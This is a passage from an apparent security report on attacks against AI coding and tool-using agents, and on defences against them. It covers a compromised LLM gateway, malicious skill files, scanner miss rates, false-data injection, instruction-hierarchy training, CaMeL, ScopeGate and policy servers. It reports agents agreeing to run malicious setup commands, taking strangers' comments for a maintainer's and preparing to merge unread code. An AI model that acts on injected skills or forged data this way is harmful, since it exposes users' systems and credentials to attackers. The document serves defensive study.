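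Some companies also use a gateway to enforce policy, for example by blocking requests that contain customer data or preventing an agent from calling certain tools. The gateway then acts as a policy server, and the agent must follow its decisions. Hostile text that fools the model does not change the gateway's rules, but an attacker who controls the gateway can change them. They could let forbidden requests through, block legitimate ones, and falsify the audit record so that every decision appears correct.

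An attacker who controls the gateway could also defeat the rules that tell a model whose instructions to follow. The model receives its role labels through the gateway, so the attacker could present their own text as an instruction from the developer or user. A model that followed those rules perfectly would then give the attacker's text more weight. The agent could also receive an altered answer and have no second copy to compare it with.

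None of these accounts reports that TeamPCP did any of this. The LiteLLM versions it altered contained code for stealing credentials, and there is no sign that the group changed anyone's policies or conversations. But the case shows that the attackers could put code into a gateway by first tampering with a scanner used to build it. A company that enforces policy outside the model no longer relies on the model's judgment, but it has to trust the gateway and every tool that can reach the passwords used to release it. Separate limits, such as a payment service's own cap on refunds, could still hold if an attacker controlled the gateway.

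### Severity, exposure and losses

OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) gives the March compromise a severity of 9.4 out of 10. The February extension received a 10.0, even though nobody has confirmed that it stole anything. CVSS scores measure what an attacker could do, not how much damage followed. The two ratings differ only in whether an attacker needs some privileges beforehand.

NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites a reconstruction by the security company CloudSEK that links the Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM compromises to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 runs of automated build jobs. NopalCyber stresses that these figures measure exposure, not confirmed victims. Some of the jobs may have had no valuable secrets to steal. Most of the affected organisations had already been exposed through Trivy before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared, so the 40-minute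 LiteLLM compromise accounts for only part of the total.

Australian police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP on 26 August. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports that the group's attacks compromised more than 1,000 organisations worldwide. Underhill (2026), in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that the group allegedly stole more than 500,000 credentials. Both figures cover the group's wider campaign, which included the Trivy compromises and a malicious release of a Python package from the communications company Telnyx on 27 March.

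Criminals used some of the stolen credentials within weeks. Trend Micro reports that a ransomware group called Vect began publishing victims' data on 15 April, and attributes the theft of that data to credentials stolen by TeamPCP. Ten days later, another criminal group published data from Checkmarx's repositories. In July, the FBI warned that attackers were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original break-ins. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* advises anyone who ran an altered version of the tool to replace every secret it could have reached, because the copied secrets still work after the tool is removed.

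## Checking rule sets and skills before an agent loads them

Attackers moved Trivy's version tags and so changed what other projects ran without touching those projects. Rule sets and skills can reach agents in the same way, so it makes sense to check them before an agent loads them. A team can pin the version, verify a signature, require a named person's approval, display hidden characters or run a scanner.

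### Fixed versions, signatures and approvals

Pinning a rule set means always loading one particular version. If the pin points to fixed content, an attacker who later takes over the project can't change what the team's agents load. A tag such as "v1.3.0" doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker may be able to move it to different content. A commit hash, a long number computed from the content, is more reliable because it changes whenever the content does. Pinning doesn't help if the chosen version was already harmful, and it delays fixes until someone adopts them.

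anywhere-agents, a tool for distributing packs of rules and skills, makes this choice explicit. A pack can update automatically, ask first or stay locked. The tool rejects automatic updates for "active" content such as skills, because they could silently install arbitrary code. Version 0.5.0 dropped this check without notice and version 0.6.0 restored it, so a team that relied on it would have been unprotected in between.

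A digital signature lets anyone with the publisher's public key check that a file hasn't changed since the publisher signed it with the matching private key. This would expose a copy that a download site had altered. But a signature shows only who published a rule, not whether the rule is sound, and someone who steals the private key can sign a harmful file. Keeping the key separate from the publishing account helps, unless the release system signs whatever it receives.

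Requiring approval from named owners stops a stranger, or one careless colleague, from changing the rules alone. But many projects have no second person to ask, and nearly all the Cursor rule files that Sun and colleagues studied had a single contributor. An owner can also approve a bad rule that looks like a good one, and can't object to text that the screen doesn't show. The Rules File Backdoor relied on such hidden text. Displaying hidden characters fixes that problem but doesn't protect against harmful advice in plain English.

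### Project CodeGuard and the OpenSSF guide

Some shared rule sets are meant to make coding agents write safer code. Cisco released one, Project CodeGuard, in October 2025. OASIS Open's *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI* (2026) announced the donation in February 2026. The coalition, known as CoSAI, is a project of OASIS Open, a standards body. Santos's *Cisco's Donation of Project CodeGuard to CoSAI* (2026) explains that Project CodeGuard combines rules that are always active with skills that agents load for tasks such as encryption or logins.

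The rules seem to help. Cisco had an agent respond to 2,717 coding prompts with and without them. Automated code analysis produced 415 findings without the rules and 264 with them, a 36% drop. Cisco was testing its own product, and a finding is not always a real flaw. According to ITdaily's *Cisco Releases CodeGuard*, Cisco warns that the rules do not guarantee secure code or replace review by colleagues.

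Project CodeGuard's *Getting Started* lists several ways to get the rules. Most developers download a ZIP file from the project's GitHub page and copy a folder into their own project, while Claude Code users install a plugin. Users of the OpenCode scaffold can load the rules directly from the project's main branch, so any change there reaches their agents without their reviewing it. Project CodeGuard advises anyone who needs a stable version to use a release tag, which is safer than a live branch but less safe than a commit hash. It also offers a monthly job that proposes updates for the team to read before accepting.

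Anyone can propose a change to Project CodeGuard's rules. The project's *Contributing*, in a version that still gives its address from before the move to CoSAI, describes a technical review followed by a regular community review before a new rule reaches the main branch. Changes to the project's software can skip the community review. This is a weak point because the software converts the rules into the files that agents load, so a fault in it could alter every rule at once. Under the general rules of OASIS Open, a governing board appoints the maintainers and approves releases, and contributors sign a licence agreement, which settles legal rights but does not guarantee that the advice is sound.

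The documented integrity checks are limited. The release process confirms that version numbers match, and the installation guide has users check that the right folders exist and then ask the agent for something like a password function. An altered copy could pass both user checks if the change affected a rule that the request didn't test. Neither guide describes a checksum (a fingerprint of a file's contents) or a signature for the downloads, although the rules themselves cover signing software. Project CodeGuard's *Releases* describes the rules in version 1.3.1 as unchanged from 1.3.0, which a user could confirm by comparing the files.

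A company that uses a copy of the rules must also trust whoever publishes that copy. Glama's *CodeGuard MCP Server* describes an independent package that delivers the rules from one central server, so a company can avoid storing 22-plus files in every project. This makes updates easier, but CoSAI's review doesn't cover the package's publisher. None of these sources reports tampering with Project CodeGuard or the package.

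The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a guide with a long sample instruction for developers to paste into their own rule files. The guide recommends taking only the relevant parts, because warnings about attacks that can't happen may lead the agent to write unnecessary or even incorrect code. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, credit two OpenSSF working groups with the text.

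The guide's source is in a public GitHub repository. The change that added it, recorded as Balter's *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions*, has "Signed-off-by" lines, which are plain text stating who submitted the work, not digital signatures. In the sample instruction, OpenSSF asks agents to verify checksums or signatures for important outside resources and to pin software by its hash. OpenSSF describes no such check for the instruction itself, and a checksum would be of little use after a developer had edited the text. A developer who pastes the instruction can at least record its source and date, so that a colleague can later compare the copy with the original.

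### How often agents recognised malicious skills

An agent might notice a malicious skill that these controls let through. Yang, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026). They used Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, both of which were available at Transurban, a toll-road company.

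The researchers took 471 commands from a public library that security teams use to imitate real attacks. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which gave 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step and also contained ordinary skills. The researchers asked agents to review the available skills and build a simple web app. The agents had two minutes and could run commands without approval.

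The attack succeeded in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs on Gemini CLI and 71.6% to 74.0% on Qwen Code. The lower figure in each range comes from a majority vote of three small models that judged the transcripts, and the higher one adds clear commitments that the vote missed. The results varied little with the model that wrote the description. The kind of harm mattered more for Qwen Code, which went along with 38.5% of the commands meant to send data out, compared with 95.5% for Gemini CLI.

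These rates mostly measure what the agents said they would do. A run counted as a success if the agent said it would run the command. A separate check confirmed that a command had actually run in only one of 5,629 runs. Yang, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, not to caution by the agents. That is plausible, but we still don't know how many agents would have carried out their stated plan.

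Even Qwen Code's stated plans were hard to judge. One judging model counted 94.8% of its runs as successes, and another counted 22.4%. A researcher labelled a sample of the disputed transcripts without seeing the models' votes. The resulting estimate was 70.9%, close to the majority vote.

The researchers interpret their rates as a lower bound on the risk because real attackers could use more elaborate disguises. But other disguises could also succeed less often. The researchers worded the command as compulsory so that agents would give it priority, and such wording also made a large difference in the AIShellJack tests.

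The agents explicitly recognised a threat in 112 runs, or 1.99% of the total. The attack failed in 843 runs, and in half of those the agent never mentioned the setup step. In another 236 the agent mentioned the step but didn't commit to it. In 74, all on Qwen Code, it skipped the step as irrelevant to the web app, though the same step might have seemed relevant to a different task. Most of the failures therefore did not happen because the agent detected a threat.

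The 1.99% is only a rough detection rate, because it includes runs in which the agent may never have examined the command. The researchers also looked for recognition only in runs where the attack failed, so they would have missed an agent that voiced suspicion and went ahead anyway, as DeepSeek did in the memory-file experiment. The result applies to two agents and one task, and neither model is among the strongest now available. It is still a good reason to check for malicious skills before an agent loads them.

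### Misses and false alarms in skill scanners

Skill hubs, the websites where people share skills, increasingly use scanners to check skills before agents load them. In February 2026, researchers found that attackers had distributed hundreds of malicious skills through one hub, ClawHub. Yang, Ying and colleagues later collected ClawHub's scan reports for about 85,000 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). NVIDIA's scanner, skillspector, advised against installing 45.8% of them, and few users will heed a warning that appears that often.

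To measure accuracy, the researchers ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some skills came from public hubs, and the researchers checked the labels of these by hand. The others came from artificial test sets. The table shows some of the results.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0.0% |
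| skillscan-security | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Fixed rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent, GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent, Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| skill-vetter | Agent, GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

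ClawHub runs skillspector and AI-Infra-Guard in addition to its own engine. No hub in the study used skill-vetter, which had the best overall balance.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 skills are malicious. ClawHub's engine would pass about 93 of the malicious ones, so a skill it cleared would be almost as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter would pass about seven, so roughly one in 1,300 of the skills it cleared would be malicious, but it would also block about 620 harmless skills.

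These figures hold only if new malicious skills resemble the ones in the test. When Yang, Ying and colleagues tested skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 on another benchmark, it missed an average of 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. They then rewrote its instructions to address the errors they had found. This improved results in eight of nine settings, but with Qwen3.6 on this benchmark, the misses rose to 114. An attacker can also test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it.

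The scanners that used language models often detected the harmful part of a skill but passed the skill anyway. This happened in 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models. The most common reason was that the skill contained only instructions and no program to carry them out. That reasoning works for ordinary software but not for skills, because an agent can follow the instructions itself. In one case, AI-Infra-Guard ruled out a prompt injection because it treated the skill's main file as trusted instructions, even though it was supposed to check whether that file could be trusted.

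Cisco's scanner does not send the model content above a size limit, and in 39 of its misses the omitted content included the skill's main instructions.

False alarms mostly came from ordinary work that looked dangerous out of context. More than a third of the mistaken findings concerned passwords, keys or local settings. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill because it sent a key back to the service that had issued it, which is how the skill logs in. Only four of 2,790 mistaken findings were invisible characters that concealed nothing, so checking for invisible characters seems to have little downside.

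Verdicts also changed between identical runs. Over three runs on one set of skills from public hubs, AI-Infra-Guard with Qwen3.6 changed its verdict on 64.3% of the skills, and skillspector on 57.4%. Overall accuracy varied much less, so a scanner can appear stable even when its verdict on a particular skill is close to random.

Other studies reached very different results with Cisco's scanner.

| Study | Setting | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
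|---|---|---|---|
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) | Default | 9% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With a language model | 15% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) | Fixed offline setting | 97.5% | 1.1% |

The studies used different skills and thresholds for counting an alarm, so no single error rate describes the scanner. Adding a language model sharply reduced misses in the larger study but made both misses and false alarms more common in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, which tested only 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

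Results from developers' tests of their own scanners call for particular caution. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the scanner SkillFortify detected 92.6% of malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, it detected 25.3% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 49.9% of harmless ones. The first paper anticipated part of this problem, noting that its harmless examples were artificial and that real skills routinely run programs and use the network.

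*SkillSentry* (2026) proposes running each skill in a test environment to check whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is turned off and whether the advertised task needs that effect. This addresses the main cause of false alarms. The paper reports very few errors for its own tool, but independent tests would be more convincing.

### Clean verdicts as safety advice

A scanner's verdict is itself safety advice, and an agent choosing a skill may read it before anything else. On agentskill.sh, the listing for *getting-started-guide*, a skill that helps people plan novels, shows a security score of 100 out of 100 and the statement that the skill "passed all security checks". Nothing suggests that this skill is harmful, but the wording makes it easy to treat "the scanner found nothing" as "the skill is safe". The listing gives no miss rate to help readers tell the two apart.

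A developer may also skip reading an unknown skill after seeing a perfect score, and an agent may treat the score as a completed review, much as Yang, Hou and colleagues suspected happened with the forged audit log. A scanner that misses most attacks could therefore leave users worse off than no scanner if they would otherwise have checked the skill themselves.

A more useful verdict would include the hash of the exact version scanned, the files the scanner read and left out, the date, and the scanner's measured error rates. The scaffold could then refuse a skill whose content no longer matched the hash. JFrog's *Get Started with the Plugins Registry* describes a small step in this direction. If a company has not turned on AI-based scanning, the registry still accepts its bundles of skills and tools but marks them "Unscanned", so a missing check does not look like a clean result.

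## Designs that treat safety advice as untrusted input

Checks made before an agent loads its rules can't cover advice that arrives while it works, such as a scanner's findings or a policy server's answer. An agent that ignored all such advice couldn't be misled by it, but would miss real flaws. Researchers have tried four ways to let agents use advice while limiting the harm from false advice. They train models to rank their sources, pass findings through a fixed format, track where each piece of data came from, or have software outside the model decide what the agent may do.

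### What genuine advice is worth

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of nine Claude agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and eight wrote code. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. Teams tended to give up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Opus 4.7, the share of cases caught was 36 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent.

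The researchers then had the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. Across the models tested, the share of cases caught rose by an estimated 15 percentage points. Making one coder responsible for safety, with the power to change any file, raised it by 26 points, and doing both raised it by 32.

The specification's effect varied between models. It did not make agents more likely to test the finished program or discover its failures, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts of the work. If so, a false specification could probably also change their decisions without prompting extra checks. The experiment did not test this, and the agents had good reason to trust the specification because their team's manager wrote it.

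Even one sentence of advice can help. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, studied whether agents copy flaws from surrounding code. They removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again, with five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Each project had two versions, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure.

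GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when the similar code was insecure. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised these figures to 100% and 68%. The reminder narrowed the gap for all five agents tested but closed it for none.

The agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it. When the researchers asked three of them to review insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in about 70% of cases.

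In a separate test on web applications, warning agents not to copy bugs from existing code reduced both the harm from bad examples and the benefit from good ones, compared with telling them to follow the existing style. An instruction to distrust security tools might likewise make agents less likely to follow good advice as well as bad.

### Training models to rank sources

OpenAI's published ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages protects an agent only if the model follows it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models to follow it.

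Under the rule they teach, the model starts with every possible response and keeps only those that the highest-ranked source's instructions allow. It then moves down the ranking. If any of the remaining responses also satisfy the next source, the model keeps only those, and if none do, it ignores the conflicting instruction. In symbols, let C<sub>i</sub> be the responses that source i allows and B<sub>i</sub> the responses left after considering it. Then B<sub>i</sub> is the overlap of B<sub>i−1</sub> and C<sub>i</sub>, unless that overlap is empty, in which case B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>.

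For example, a developer forbids the model from revealing a PIN, the user asks for a reply in French, and a web page contains an instruction to reveal the PIN. The model should reply in French and keep the PIN secret.

Each training exercise has a high-ranked instruction and a short program that can check whether a response follows it. An attacking model writes a conflicting message from a lower-ranked source, tries it on the model in training and revises it. The program then checks the model's final response, and training reinforces responses that pass. Some exercises include harmless requests that look forbidden, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

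Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Its average score on 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Human attackers who could keep revising their messages succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second check on the trained model's output lowered their success rate to 7.1%.

The training modestly reduced the quality of the model's answers. Its chat answers won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model, down from 71%, and its score on a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The model also remained vulnerable to attackers who adapt. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished version, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

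Training sets can also leave out important kinds of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had no examples of one goal conflicting with another. Training on such examples made two small open models follow the instruction hierarchy better on tasks that were not in their training data.

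The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes models give more weight to text with a privileged label. If a scaffold mistakenly labelled a scanner's report as a system message, a well-trained model would be more likely to follow instructions in it.

Even a model that ranked its sources perfectly could still believe a false finding, because the rule only resolves conflicts between instructions.

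### False data instead of false orders

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of attacks in which an outsider writes text that the model mistakes for information from a reliable tool, such as the name of a comment's author. The agent continues with the user's task but relies on the false data.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI that make the agents mistake where text came from. In one, the agents took a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's and prepared to run the command it recommended. In another, the user asked the agents to review a proposed change to a project, and they mistook part of its description for the code itself, judged it harmless and prepared to merge code they had not read. They asked the user for approval first, but gave reasons based on the same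 mistake, so the request offered little protection.

The main experiment used GPT-5.2 on simulated tasks in email, chat, file storage, banking and travel planning. It compared 935 attacks that injected orders with 108 that injected false data. With no added defence, the orders succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false data 49.1%. Training had apparently made the model very good at rejecting orders in these tests without making it good at rejecting false data.

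The added defences also worked well against orders, and none let more than 0.7% through. The table shows how they performed against false data.

| Defence | What it does | False data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for injected orders in incoming text | 50.0% |
| LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck | Checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
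| IsolateGPT | Plans the steps first, then carries them out separately | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes genuine data fields hard to imitate | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | Keeps outside text away from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Checks actions against a policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence | 0.0% |

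Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 attacks, because they didn't contain the kind of orders it looks for. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of them to a person but gave the right reason for only one. It was checking whether the agent's actions matched the user's request, and they did.

Choi and colleagues assumed that nobody had tampered with the tools and that the attacker had to disguise false data as tool output. Someone who has tampered with a scanner needs no disguise, because the false findings arrive in the scanner's genuine fields. Random field names almost halved the attack's success rate in the study, but they would do nothing against a tampered scanner.

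### Passing findings through a fixed format

A scaffold can prevent an agent from reading a report's free text. For a package scanner, a separate program could read the report and copy out the package's name, its installed version, the fixed version and the severity. The program would reject invalid values, such as a severity outside a short list or a package the project doesn't use, and pass only the valid ones to the agent. If the scanner had quoted an attacker's instructions from a web page, they would not reach the agent, because no field could hold them.

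If the report is ordinary prose, a simple program may not be able to find the values. A second model without access to tools can extract them instead. The main model chooses actions using the extracted values but never reads the report. CaMeL works this way when it runs without a policy.

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, this arrangement reduced the success rate of false data from 49.1% to 25.0%. The attacks that still succeeded led the second model to extract wrong values, which the main model then used. When a report has a strict structure, an ordinary program should avoid this mistake because it follows exact rules about where each field begins and ends. A second model therefore makes sense only for reports that lack such a structure.

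Another defence has the scaffold add an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field and tell the model to trust only fields with that code. In simple questions about structured records, this cut attack success from between 31.3% and 43.3%, depending on the model, to 3.0% or less. It worked less well in full agent tasks, where an agent adding up a list of transactions, for example, could include a forged entry despite its wrong code. Agents with this defence completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without it.

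The main drawback of a fixed format is that it leaves out information. A flaw might matter only if a program accepts uploads, or the repaired version might break the login page. A scanner's report could include these details, but an agent that received only a version number and a severity rating would not get them.

Cleaning the free text instead also has a drawback. When the researchers removed characters that a model might mistake for a record's structure, attacks on structured records succeeded at most 3.0% of the time. But accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because the cleaning also damaged useful text such as web addresses and file paths.

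No format can tell whether a value is true. "Severe" is a valid severity even when the package is sound.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a research system from 2025, limits what untrusted data can be used for. If a user asked an agent to pay this month's invoice from a regular supplier, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The main model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program finds the invoice, reads the amount and pays the supplier.
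2. A special interpreter runs the program and records the source of each value. The amount came from the invoice, for example, and the account number came from the company's supplier list.
3. Anything the program calculates from a value inherits that value's record.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the records against a policy. The policy might accept an amount from the invoice but require the account number to come from the supplier list.

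A false account number on the invoice could not redirect this payment, but an inflated amount could still get through unless the policy also checked the amount.

CaMeL's strict mode also tracks indirect influence. If text in the invoice determined whether the program made a payment, the interpreter would treat the payment as influenced by the invoice, even if every payment detail came from elsewhere.

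CaMeL's strict mode stopped all 108 false-data attacks, but agents using it completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks. The normal mode did little better than CaMeL without a policy, partly because a programming error lost the record of a value's source when the second model extracted the value. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Kashyap and colleagues note that adding CaMeL to an existing agent requires rebuilding the software that runs the agent's tools.

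Safety advice is especially hard to treat as untrusted input because it often has to determine what the agent does. If a user asks an agent to fix whatever a scanner finds, the agent has to use the scanner's output to choose which packages to fix. A policy that prevented this would make the task impossible, but allowing it would let the agent act on false findings.

### Legitimate tool use that looks like an attack

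Some newer defences let outside data affect which actions an agent takes, but estimate how strongly it influenced an action and treat strong influence as a warning sign. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this distinguishes attacks from legitimate work.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. The user might supply Alice's account number, or the agent might look it up with a banking tool. The user has authorised the same payment either way, but the tool has more influence when it supplies the number.

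The researchers built 24 such pairs, changing only where the necessary value came from. They used two models to calculate an influence score based on CausalArmor, one of these defences. Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 pairs, with both models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one.

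Unauthorised actions still received higher suspicion scores on average, but a threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25.0% of them with one model and 37.5% with the other.

Two complete defences also interfered with legitimate work. On 200 test inputs, AgentWatcher, in which a model examines the text influencing the agent, reduced attack success from 16% to 0% but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 60% to 28%. AttriGuard, which checks whether the agent would still take an action if outside text had less control over it, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference was not statistically clear, so there was no evidence that AttriGuard blocked unauthorised actions more often than authorised ones.

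AttriGuard's result came from how it chose which actions to review. It passed an action without review if the action matched a comparison run in which outside text had less control. This let through 57.5% of unauthorised actions and 29.2% of authorised ones. The review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but a smaller share of them reached it.

AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues followed 14 tasks to the end. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. The test also showed what happened after a block, which counting blocked actions alone would not. The agent usually went on to do what the user wanted after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, but the user didn't get the intended result in any of the nine cases where it blocked an authorised one.

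Such a defence would probably also flag an agent that upgrades a package because of a scanner's finding. The scanner is supposed to strongly influence what the agent does, and the strength of that influence doesn't show whether the finding is true.

### Limiting who may make a claim

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, propose checking whether a source has the right to make a particular claim. They studied agents that choose between two software packages after reading the publishers' descriptions. In the attack, one publisher falsely states that the competing package is no longer maintained. Because the publisher uses its own account and gives no orders, neither a signature check nor a search for injected instructions detects the attack.

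Under the proposed rule, a publisher may describe its own package, but it may describe someone else's only if the package registry has given it authority over that kind of claim. For example, the registry might authorise a recognised security team to report flaws in other publishers' packages. The check doesn't need to establish whether a claim is true, which the registry often couldn't do.

To apply the rule, a model checks each description for claims about the competing package. Software then compares that package with the publisher's registered identity. If the publisher has no right to make a claim, the system removes the sentence containing it and the agent chooses again.

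In the main comparison, the false claim changed an undefended agent's choice in 131 of 144 decisions. The check stopped 130 of these attacks and changed none of 348 choices between genuine packages. With a strict policy, CaMeL refused all 348 genuine choices, and with looser policies it stopped none of the attacks. Louck and colleagues had to write these policies themselves, because CaMeL came with none for package registries.

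When the researchers presented each description as a statement by its publisher, the attack still succeeded in all 72 cases tested. A warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. Attaching a note to the suspicious sentence itself reduced them to three, but in one of these the model mistook the note for the registry's own warning about the honest package. The note seems to have given authority to the text it was meant to weaken, like the tool labels that made graders easier to fool.

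The check was less effective on a wider range of 13 other models. The attack succeeded in 50.7% of their decisions, and 10.3% of these successes remained after the system removed the sentence. The attack probably did not cause all of these remaining choices, since models still chose the attacker's package in 6.6% of the cases after the researchers deleted the entire descriptions.

The check also doesn't stop a publisher from making false claims about its own package, including that it is secure. And it can't distinguish a security researcher who warns about someone else's package from a dishonest competitor unless the registry has recognised the researcher. Louck and colleagues warn that a registry that doesn't recognise researchers will suppress genuine security warnings. Scanners would need the same recognition, because they exist to make claims about other people's software. If someone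 tampered with a recognised scanner, its false findings would pass the check.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Software outside the model can check an agent's action before it happens, whatever led the model to choose it. Mellafe Zuvic built a small program of this kind, ScopeGate, to fill the gap found in three toolkits for building agents. For each action, ScopeGate asks whether:

- the tool is on an approved list;
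- restricted values, such as an account number, are on their own approved lists;
- any amount of money is within a set limit;
- the request has an identifier that prevents accidental repeats, if the tool requires one.

It refuses the action if any check fails or if the program encounters an error.

ScopeGate refused all 48 unauthorised actions in a fixed set. An attacking model then had 40 attempts and could read the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate also refused all 29 unauthorised actions among those attempts. In a simulated payment service, two models tried to send money to the attacker's account in all ten trials, and none of the payments went through.

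These are tests of the author's own tool. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate actions in one test, but ten is too few to show that it rarely blocks them. A tool that blocked one legitimate action in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>).

ScopeGate's protection depends on who writes its rules. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy may come from a model's output, even if the model produced it before the agent started work. For example, if a model compiled the list of approved accounts from company email, an attacker could get an account onto the list by sending an email. ScopeGate would then approve payments to that account.

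The rules also need to cover the values an attacker might falsify. Progent, which checks actions in a similar way, reduced the success rate of false-data attacks from 49.1% to 22.2% in tests by Choi and colleagues. It blocked attacks when its policy restricted the value the attacker had falsified, but missed others where the policy left that value unrestricted. Writing such detailed rules for every tool takes a lot of work, and someone has to update them as the tools change.

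Argus, a system by Kashyap and colleagues, avoids some of this work by deriving its policy from the user's request. It runs in the core of the Linux operating system and monitors what the agent's programs do, such as opening files or contacting other computers. Across four models, it stopped between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, with an average of 74.1%, while the agents still completed at least 96.8% of ordinary tasks. Argus can work with existing agents without changes to their code. But it can only act on what programs do, so a false statement in an otherwise ordinary report would probably not trigger it.

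### A policy server that advises and one that decides

Suppose a company allows refunds of up to $100, paid only to the customer's original card. An agent reads a hostile email requesting a $2,000 refund to a different card and consults a policy server.

If the server only gives advice, the model still determines whether the refund tool runs. It might act on a forged message that a manager has since approved the refund. It might also check a $100 refund with the server and then send $2,000, or never consult the server. The refund tool can't detect any of this because it has no access to the server's responses.

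If the server decides, the refund tool accepts only requests that come through the server. The server checks the amount and card in the request and refuses it, even if the email has completely convinced the model.

A server that decides whether to allow a refund can also give the model advice. When it refuses one, it can return the reason, so that the agent can offer the customer a refund that the policy allows. Argus similarly stops only the offending program and sends the agent an explanation, which lets the agent find another way to finish the task.

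False safety advice can still do harm when the model no longer makes the decision. Suppose a policy server blocks any software release in which a scanner reports a severe flaw. A false report would then stop the release even if the agent recognised that it was false. The company would need a way for an authorised person, but not the agent, to override the block.

### Tracing a false finding through the four designs

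In ClawSafety, a compliance dashboard displayed a false alert that a recorded value did not match the live system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the alert and repeated it in an incident report. The following descriptions of how each design would handle that alert are based on reasoning, not tests.

Training the model to rank its sources would probably make no difference for this alert, because the alert contained no order and reporting mismatches was part of the agent's task. Such training would help with the two similar alerts that did contain orders, but Sonnet 4.6 had already refused to follow those.

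A fixed format would reduce the alert to the record's name, the two values and the dashboard's name. This would remove alarming language, but the false mismatch would still fit the format, so the agent would probably still report it.

Provenance tracking would record that the claim came from the dashboard, but the effect would depend on the policy. A ban on outside data in reports would block the false finding, but it would also block most true ones, since incident reports need that data. A more practical policy would require the report to name the dashboard as the claim's only source. The false finding would still appear in the report, but the vice president who received the report would have a reason to check the claim.

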